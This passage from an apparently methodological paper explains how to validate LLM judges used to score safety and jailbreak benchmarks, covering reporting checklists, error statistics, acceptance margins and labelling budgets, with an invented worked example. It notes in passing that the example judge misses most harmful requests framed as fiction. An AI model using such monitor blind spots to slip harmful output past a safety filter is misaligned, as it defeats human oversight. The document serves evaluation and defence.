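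Bin Safi's eight-item minimum is the only one of these lists written for jailbreak tests. It covers the judge's identity, the number of outputs in each class, the exact rubric, rules for answers that neither refuse nor provide harmful content, decoding temperatures and the judge's disagreement with itself, the source of the harmful requests, any human annotation, and the rates of both compliance and non-refusal. The source of the requests matters because, with the same judge and target model, 58.1% of responses to requests from one benchmark were not refusals, compared with 42.8% for another, though part of that gap came from a different mix of topics. A paper can satisfy the item on human annotation by stating that there was none, so it can meet all eight requirements without any evidence of the judge's error rates.

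Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol: report kappa as the main figure, swap the order of answers, repeat each judgment at least three times, use at least two benchmarks, and check highly repeatable judges for position bias. The protocol suits judges that compare two answers. A judge that labels one response at a time has no order to swap, and the five steps don't distinguish its misses from its false alarms.

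*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) has the longest list, with 45 questions about an evaluation's purpose, design and consequences. These include questions about results broken down by group, plans for re-evaluation, and the harm that wrong results could cause. But the list doesn't specify which statistic to use, so a researcher could answer the question about validation with a correlation.

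The medical and AI lists recommend reporting more than one coefficient, and most also recommend describing the instrument exactly. They differ most on uncertainty. Every medical list includes some measure of it, but none of the three shorter AI lists includes confidence intervals, although Rao and Callison-Burch explain elsewhere in their paper how to calculate them.

### A minimum report

The table combines these lists. Requirements marked "Inferred" do not appear in this form in any of the lists, but follow from the ways judges have failed.

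| What to report | Question it answers | Common mistake | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges that give scores** | | | |
| Bias (judge minus human), with interval | Does the judge score too high or too low on average? | Taking "not significant" to mean "no bias" | Bland–Altman lists |
| Limits of agreement, with intervals | How wrong can a single score be? | Using the normal formula on a short scale with skewed errors | Bland–Altman lists |
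| Difference plot, or differences for each human score | Does the bias change along the scale? | Giving only an overall average | Bland–Altman lists |
| Two-by-two table at the benchmark's threshold | Do people and the judge count the same outputs as violations? | Checking only the extremes of the scale | Inferred, by extending STARD to scores |
| **Judges that give verdicts** | | | |
| Full two-by-two table, plus undecided cases | How many misses and false alarms were there? | Deleting outputs that the judge refused to read | STARD, Rao and Callison-Burch |
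| Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals | What share of harmful outputs does the judge catch, and what share of safe ones does it pass? | Dividing misses by all outputs | STARD |
| **Both** | | | |
| Acceptance margin | How much error would change the decision? | Choosing it after seeing the results | Bland–Altman lists; a separate margin for each use is inferred |
| Sampling method and sample size | Which outputs do the results apply to? | Having people read only flagged outputs | STARD, GRRAS |
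| Distribution of human ratings | Did the sample include enough harmful and borderline cases? | Testing on plain refusals and flagrant harm | STARD |
| Human–human agreement | How closely do people match each other? | Comparing the judge with an average but people with single raters | Bland–Altman lists, as repeatability |
| Results for each named subgroup | Does the judge fail on some models, attacks or languages? | Looking for groups after seeing the data | Optional in STARD; the requirement is inferred |
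| Judge version, prompt and settings | Which judge did people test? | Upgrading the judge after validation | STARD, GRRAS, Bin Safi |
| Corrected violation rate, with interval | What rate would people have found? | Borrowing error rates from another data set | Inferred |
| Correlation (optional) | How closely do the scores follow a line or an order? | Reporting it alone | None needed |

If a judge grades several criteria, the benchmark should report separate error rates for each, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends. The paper also notes that without human labels or reworded instructions, a researcher can't answer any question about the judge itself. In that case, the usual reliability coefficients describe only the outputs and the rubric.

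For scores on a short scale, the share of differences within one point usefully supplements the limits of agreement. *Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation* reports both measures for doctors' and patients' ratings of the same consultations on a five-point scale. On one question, 88% of the pairs were within a point, but the limits ran from −1.56 to +2.36. The 88% alone would not show that patients sometimes gave much higher ratings than their doctors.

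Publishing a checklist does little by itself. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations which found that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the first STARD checklist appeared. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies in a radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% properly reported the two-by-two table, the intended sample size or the handling of indeterminate results. Gerke describes a review that found no improvement after two physiology and pharmacology journals ran a series of editorials on statistics.

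Benchmark developers could publish a file with the human rating, judge rating, subgroup and sampling weight for every validated output, so that anyone could calculate the statistics the paper left out. The file needn't contain the harmful text. Bin Safi released labels and item identifiers in this way and kept the responses under restricted access.

### How to set an acceptance margin

Bolboacă (2019), in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, repeats Bland and Altman's rule that researchers should set acceptable limits beforehand, on clinical grounds. Even Gerke, who knows the rule, broke it in a worked example comparing measurements of a heart chamber. The team had not set a margin, so they had to decide afterwards whether limits of about ±2.4 cm² were close enough.

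Bolboacă also gives 0.80 as the minimum acceptable kappa between raters for clinical laboratory measurements. A fixed minimum doesn't suit a safety benchmark, because kappa falls when harm is rare, even if the judge is equally good. The margin must depend on how people will use the judge's output.

If the judge acts on single outputs, the margin is a limit on each kind of error. For example, if a chatbot would send users 2,000 harmful responses a month without a filter and its operator can tolerate 100, the judge may miss at most 5% of harmful responses. If the chatbot also sends a million harmless responses and the operator can tolerate blocking 5,000, the false alarm rate may be at most 0.5%. For a judge that gives scores, the margin depends on the distance to the threshold. If the filter blocks scores of 7 and above, and must block everything that people score 9, the judge may score those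 outputs at most 2 points too low. The limits of agreement have to meet that standard at the top of the scale, because an average over all outputs is little evidence of the judge's error there.

If the benchmark publishes a violation rate, the margin applies to the judge's net error. Suppose a developer releases models with a rate below 7%. A judge that reads 2 points low would allow the release of a model with a true rate just under 9%. If the developer could accept that but nothing worse, the margin is 2 percentage points. The net error is:

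bias in the rate = (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate − prevalence × miss rate

At a prevalence of 5%, a judge with no false alarms could miss 40% of the harm and underestimate the harm rate by only 2 percentage points. If it also had a false alarm rate of 2.1%, the two errors would almost exactly cancel in the estimated rate, but the judge would still miss too much harm to work as a filter.

For a ranking, a bias common to all models matters much less, and the margin limits how much the bias may differ between them. If the benchmark treats a 4-point gap between two models as a real difference, the judge's bias must differ by less than 4 points between those models. Checking this takes many labels. When a judge gets a share *w* of its verdicts wrong, the number of labelled outputs needed from each model to estimate the difference in bias to within ±*m* is about:

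n = 2w × (1.96/m)²

If 8% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, a benchmark needs about 380 human-rated outputs per model for a margin of ±4 points, and about 1,540 for ±2. Few benchmarks could afford that many ratings for 20 models, so most should report models with close scores as tied.

After setting the margin, the evaluator compares it with the whole confidence interval, as in an equivalence test. Bolboacă similarly advises judging kappa by the lower end of its interval.

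### How many outputs do people need to label?

A perfect record on a small sample is weak evidence. If a judge's true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches all of *n* harmful outputs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect record:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a judge catches all 30 harmful outputs in a random sample of harmful outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate, m, is 9.5%. Lowering that bound to about 1% takes 300 harmful outputs, again with no misses. The table also gives the bound if the judge misses one output, and the number of random outputs people would have to read to find enough harmful ones when 5% are harmful.

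| Harmful outputs labelled | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss | Random outputs to read at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 600 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 1,180 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6,000 |

These numbers are minimums, because a good judge can fail by chance. A judge with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300. An evaluator who wants to confirm a miss rate below 1% should either use a larger sample or expect to reject some judges that are good enough.

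For scores, each limit of agreement is uncertain by about 3.4*s*/√*n* either way, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of outputs. If *s* is 1.5 points, the uncertainty is 0.8 points with 40 outputs, 0.5 with 100 and 0.25 with 400. Gerke mentions two rules of thumb from medicine: at least 100 subjects, or 50 subjects with three readings by each method. The second rule doesn't transfer well to automated judges, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

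Correlations need intervals too. The usual method converts *r* to a quantity *z* that is closer to normally distributed:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.86 on 40 items, Fisher's *z* is 1.293 and its standard error is 1/√37, or 0.164. The 95% interval for *z* is 1.293 ± 0.322, or 0.971 to 1.615. Converting back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives 0.75 to 0.92. For a Spearman correlation such as Bloom's, a common adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ρ²/2), which widens the interval to 0.72–0.93. Judges at the two ends of that range would differ greatly in the size of their errors.

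### A completed report for an invented judge

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of 12,000 outputs and a judge that gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 7. The developer will release a model if its violation rate is below 7%, and also wants to use the judge as a filter. Three people score a random sample of 600 outputs using only the labelled points 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the median of their scores is the human reference.

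| Human score | Outputs | Average difference (judge minus human) | Outputs the judge scored 7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | −0.15 | 3 |
| 7 | 30 | −1.00 | 6 |
| 9 | 30 | −1.20 | 30 |

The completed report, with 95% intervals in brackets, looks like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Acceptance margins, set beforehand | Bias in the violation rate within 2 points; miss rate below 10% |
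| Judge | Named model and version, with full prompt and temperature |
| Sample | 600 outputs drawn at random from the benchmark, one per prompt |
| Human ratings | 60 outputs at or above the threshold, 60 just below it, 480 well below |
| Human–human agreement | Each rater caught, on average, 92% of the outputs that both other raters called violations |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 |
| Bias in scores | −0.06 points (−0.11 to −0.01) |
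| Limits of agreement | −1.3 to +1.1 by the normal formula; −2 to +1 by percentiles |
| Two-by-two table | 36 caught, 24 missed, 3 false alarms, 537 correctly passed; none undecided |
| Sensitivity | 60% (47% to 71%) |
| Specificity | 99.4% (98.4% to 99.8%) |
| Harmful outputs caught, by request type | Plain requests 27 of 30 (74% to 97%); requests framed as fiction 9 of 30 (17% to 48%) |
| Bias in violation rate | −3.5 points (−5.2 to −1.8) |
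| Violation rate on all 12,000 outputs | 6.2% by the judge; 9.7% corrected (8.0% to 11.4%) |

This judge would look excellent in a paper that reported only the correlation, and most of the other summary statistics look good too. The average bias is tiny, 96.5% of the judge's scores are within a point of the human scores, and the judge and the human raters put 95.5% of outputs on the same side of the threshold. The 400 harmless outputs, which the judge scores almost perfectly, dominate these figures. The judge's errors are concentrated in outputs that humans scored 7, where a score one point too low turns a violation into a pass.

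The judge fails both margins. It misses 40% of the harmful outputs, and the whole interval for that rate is well above 10%. A single human rater catches 92% on a similar comparison, so the task itself isn't the problem. The error also changes the release decision. The developer would release the model based on the judge's figure of 6.2%, but the whole interval for the corrected rate is above 7%.

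The developer could also use the report to improve the judge. If 18 of the 24 harmful outputs the judge missed had a score of 6, lowering the threshold to 6 would raise its sensitivity to 90%. With 60 harmful outputs, the interval for the miss rate would still run from 5% to 20%, so the judge would not yet meet the margin. The developer would also need to test the new threshold on fresh outputs, because it was chosen to fit these.

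### The cost of human labels

Validating a judge takes far fewer human ratings than replacing it would, so validation may still be feasible for developers who can't afford to have people rate every output. At five minutes per rating, the 1,800 ratings in the example take 150 hours, while having three people rate all 12,000 outputs would take 3,000 hours.

The objection is stronger when harm is rare, since raters might have to read 6,000 random outputs to find 300 harmful ones. Targeted sampling reduces the work. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend mixing random and difficult cases in the test set and doing the most intensive testing on a small, targeted sample. Oster and colleagues did something similar with breast biopsies. They drew a sample from 19,498 eligible biopsies, with extra cases from two diagnoses that are rare and hard to classify, and planned to adjust for prevalence in the analysis.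 Their three experts had to review only 336 cases to produce a test set of 240.

For a judge, the evaluator can sample by score. Suppose 500 of a benchmark's 10,000 outputs are harmful and the judge behaves as follows:

| Judge's score | Outputs | Harmful | Labelled by people | Harmful outputs they would typically find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 600 | 450 | 200 | 150 |
| Just below | 900 | 40 | 300 | 13 |
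| Low | 8,500 | 10 | 300 | 0 |

With 800 labels, human raters find about 13 unsafe outputs that the judge missed, whereas a random sample of 800 outputs would contain about four. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated sensitivity of 450/(450 + 39), or 92%, close to the true 90%.

The saving is limited, though. Finding no harm in 300 low-scoring outputs is still consistent with a harm rate of 1%, which would mean 85 missed outputs among 8,500 and a sensitivity of only 78%. Unequal weights also reduce precision. In Bin Safi's two stratified samples, 99 and 89 human labels gave only about as much precision as 59 and 33 random ones for estimating the overall compliance rate.

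Collecting harmful outputs from attack tests, where they are common, reduces the reading needed to test for rare misses. If half the responses are harmful, people need to read 600 to find 300. These outputs have to resemble the harmful outputs in the benchmark, because a judge that catches every obviously harmful answer may still miss subtle ones.

The work can also be spread out, because a judge needs regular checks anyway. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change hosted models without notice. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled outputs each month takes no human time and can detect a change in the judge. Some verdicts will differ between runs even if the judge hasn't changed. Bin Safi's reference judge gave inconsistent answers across three calls on 12.1% of one set of responses, but its compliance rate varied by only 0.4 points. The warning sign is therefore a drop in sensitivity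 or a shift in the compliance rate beyond this normal variation.

Human audits have to cover new outputs as well, including ones the judge passed. If people read 50 random passed outputs a month and find no harm in a year, at most about 0.5% of the passed outputs were harmful. That figure is an average over the year, so the harmful share could have been much higher in the last month if the judge got worse then.

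A developer with no budget for human labels can still publish the judge's prompt, version and class counts, and state that nobody checked its verdicts. The developer should then report the result as the share of outputs the judge flagged, since the violation rate is unknown.
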